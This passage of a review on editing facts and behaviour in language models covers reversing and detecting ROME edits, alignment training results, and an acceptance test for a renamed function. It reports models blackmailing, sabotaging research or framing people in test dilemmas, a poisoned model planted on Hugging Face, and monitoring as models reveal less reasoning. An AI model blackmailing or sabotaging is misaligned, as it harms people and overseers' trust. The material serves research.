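A ROME edit adds one strong component to the matrix, so the largest parts of the matrix tend to contain much of the edit. The method works without the original weights or any knowledge of the edit. At the best k for each model, it restored the original next token for 94.5 percent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 80 percent in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 62.9 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. These edits changed ordinary facts, but an edit meant to hide dangerous information in an open model would probably be no harder to reverse.

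Tests for this use should therefore include situations unlike those in the training data, long conversations with a hostile user and, for open models, attempts to reverse the change.

### Whether to keep editing

Researchers disagree about how to respond to these failures, and some think the approach is unsound. Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that precise edits conflict with complete meaning. Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT may only ever suppress facts, because their edits work by making later layers attend too strongly to the new signal. By their standard, an edit that makes Lyon the capital of France should change the answers to all related questions.

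Holmov and colleagues tested whether edits need this mechanism by applying their weight-zeroing mask while ROME was making new edits. ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude the masked weights are necessary for an edit to succeed, but more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. The experiment covered only ROME, and an editor with a different objective might not depend on the same weights.

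Other researchers blame the evaluations and expect better ones to lead to better editors. Jung and colleagues' results give this view some support. Adding unrelated chat examples to the training raised performance on multiple-choice questions from almost complete failure to a majority of correct choices. A failure that looks fundamental can therefore have a cause that is easy to fix. But researchers may tune editors to the new tests, and the edits may again fail elsewhere.

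A third group would supply changes through documents in the prompt or through broader training. Both give the model more of a change's consequences than a single sentence does, and both have worked better than narrow edits when tested on those consequences. But documents help less when a search tool has to find them, and broader training can make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones.

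For now, the evidence favours documentation for API changes, and broader training for facts that the model must use in many settings without a reminder. A narrow edit is reasonable when the developer knows the prompts in advance. These results don't rule out a weight edit that carries meaning. Whatever the method, the tests should include cases where repeating the edit's new words would be wrong.

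### The same question about training behaviour

The 2023 essay expressed doubt that editing facts could align a model, but expressed hope for methods that edit goals and actions, or a model's understanding of a larger system such as the rules of a programming language. It cited John Wentworth's proposal to "retarget the search", in which researchers with perfect tools for understanding a model would redirect it toward a different goal.

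*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how it aligns its Claude models, describes broader training with synthetic documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning, instead of edits. These training runs use millions of tokens and aim to change how a model acts across many situations rather than one answer. But they raise a similar question about whether the model learns a principle or only the behaviour in the examples.

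The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained it on different sets of conversations.

| Training data | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, model acts well | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, model acts well and discusses its ethics | about 30 | about 3 |
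| The same kind of data, larger set | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The model trained to give advice had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's audit, although the user, not the model, faced the dilemma in its training data. Training on cases like the test can therefore make the test less useful, because the score improves while behaviour elsewhere stays much the same.

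Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone. Their comparison supports this, but the data sets also differed in response quality. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. Advice about ethical problems was therefore not enough by itself, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better reasons from that of better advice.

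In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. To check whether models had only memorized the constitution, the researchers compared several. Models that recalled more of it also answered open questions better and blackmailed less. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved all three scores without one causing another.

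Two other findings suggest that good behaviour can depend on a name. Before the new training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the dilemma was not called Claude. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The first result resembles a ROME edit, which takes effect through the subject's name, but there is no evidence that the mechanism is the same.

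Results from other training experiments are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on aligned documents scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on misaligned documents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and in audits with several turns of conversation. The agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, which may have made a fix that suited only one benchmark less likely to succeed.

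Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also warns that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future, because newer models write out less of their thinking. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on ways to monitor models' internal activity directly.

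### Finding an edit that nobody declared

Someone who downloads an open model may not know that anyone has edited it. The 2023 essay describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers edited one falsehood into a model and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Nobody detected the falsehood until the researchers disclosed it. A shallow edit is especially hard to find by asking questions, because the model may still answer questions about related facts as it did before the edit.

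*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, trained classifiers to tell edited facts from ordinary ones in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, using the model's last hidden state and its 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. F1 scores ranged from 98.0 percent for ROME edits in GPT-J to 53.6 percent for MEND edits in GPT-2 XL, where guessing would give about 50. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of flagged facts that were edits, and R is recall, the share of edits that the classifier flagged. ROME edits are easier to detect because they make the model assign an unusually high probability to the new answer.

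This method only works if you have a list of suspect facts and know which editor made the changes. The paper also kept only edits that worked on a rephrased prompt, so its scores don't cover the shallowest edits.

Youssef and colleagues used EditScope to infer the new answer from the edited weights alone, without needing a list. They put 600 edited versions of one weight matrix into the model in turn, always with the same prompt of five meaningless tokens, and trained the other weights in that layer until the model produced each edit's new answer. On unseen ROME edits, EditScope recovered the new answer in 99.4 percent of cases for GPT-2 XL, 96.5 percent for Llama-3-8B and 91.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. For types of relation that were not in its training data, the rates were 99.7, 91.2 and 87.5 percent.

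EditScope might recover "Friedrich Merz" without showing which question the edit changed. To tell whether a matrix had been edited, the researchers removed its largest parts one after another and counted how many different continuations the model gave to ordinary text. Llama-3-8B averaged 1.84 different continuations with edited weights and 1.36 with unedited ones.

General damage is a less reliable sign of an edit. Holmov and colleagues found that ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity on Wikipedia text from 17.8 to 44.5, but Llama-3.2 3B's only from 9.46 to 9.59. An auditor who has the original weights can compare them with the current ones. But finding an edit doesn't show how deeply the model has adopted it, so developers should publish a list of their edits along with the test results for each.

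### An acceptance test for the renamed function

Suppose a developer edits a code model to use math.square_root. To test the edit, the developer needs two copies of Python, an old one with only math.sqrt and a new one with only math.square_root. The developer should write the test tasks before making the edit and keep them out of its training data. The thresholds below are suggestions for an assistant whose code a programmer will review.

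1. Choose the tasks. Give the unedited model tasks that call for a square root without mentioning one. Keep 60 for which it calls math.sqrt and passes every test in old Python five times out of five. *Pass condition:* all of these programs fail in new Python, which confirms that the test environment works.
2. Write new programs. Give the edited model the same 60 tasks. *Pass condition:* no program fails in new Python because of how it computes a square root, and at least 54 call math.square_root. The other six may use workarounds.
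3. Update old files. Ask the model to update 20 files that import sqrt from the math library and also call numpy.sqrt. *Pass condition:* all 20 run in new Python and give the same output as before.
4. Withhold the new name. Repeat the 60 tasks but ask for code that runs in old Python, then ask 20 differently worded questions about the function's former name. *Pass condition:* no program calls math.square_root, and at least 19 answers give math.sqrt. A model that has only swapped one name for the other could pass step 2 but would fail here.
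5. Judge consequences. Show the model 20 pairs of statements, one true and one false, such as "math.square_root takes one number" and "math.square_root takes two numbers". *Pass condition:* it judges both statements correctly in at least 18 pairs. A model that calls everything true would get no pairs right.
6. Add old code and objections. Repeat step 2 with a file full of math.sqrt calls in the prompt. Then hold 20 conversations in which a user insists, without evidence, that math.square_root doesn't exist, and 20 in which the user pastes an error message from old Python. *Pass condition:* the results still meet the conditions of step 2, and the model keeps the new name in at least 18 of the first 20 conversations and switches to math.sqrt in at least 18 of the others.
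7. Check for side effects. Run 200 unrelated programming tasks ten times with the unedited model and once with the edited one. *Pass condition:* the edited model scores no lower than the worst of the ten runs.
8. Compare with documentation. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with the unedited model and a short release note in the prompt. *Pass condition:* the edited model does at least as well at every step. Otherwise the developer should use the release note.

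A pass is stronger evidence when the test includes more tasks. If the model gets the square root wrong on a share p of such tasks, the chance of seeing no such failure in 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 4.9 percent, so seeing none in step 2 is good evidence that the failure rate is under 5 percent. Equally good evidence that it is under 1 percent would take 299 tasks without a failure. Both figures apply only to tasks like the ones tested. The developer should repeat the whole test after any further edit, because edits can damage one another.

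Current editing methods would probably fail step 2, which requires the model to use the new name in 90 percent of programs. The best result on new problems in the revised study by Chhetri and colleagues was 19 percent. That figure combines renames with harder changes, so the rate for renames alone may be higher.
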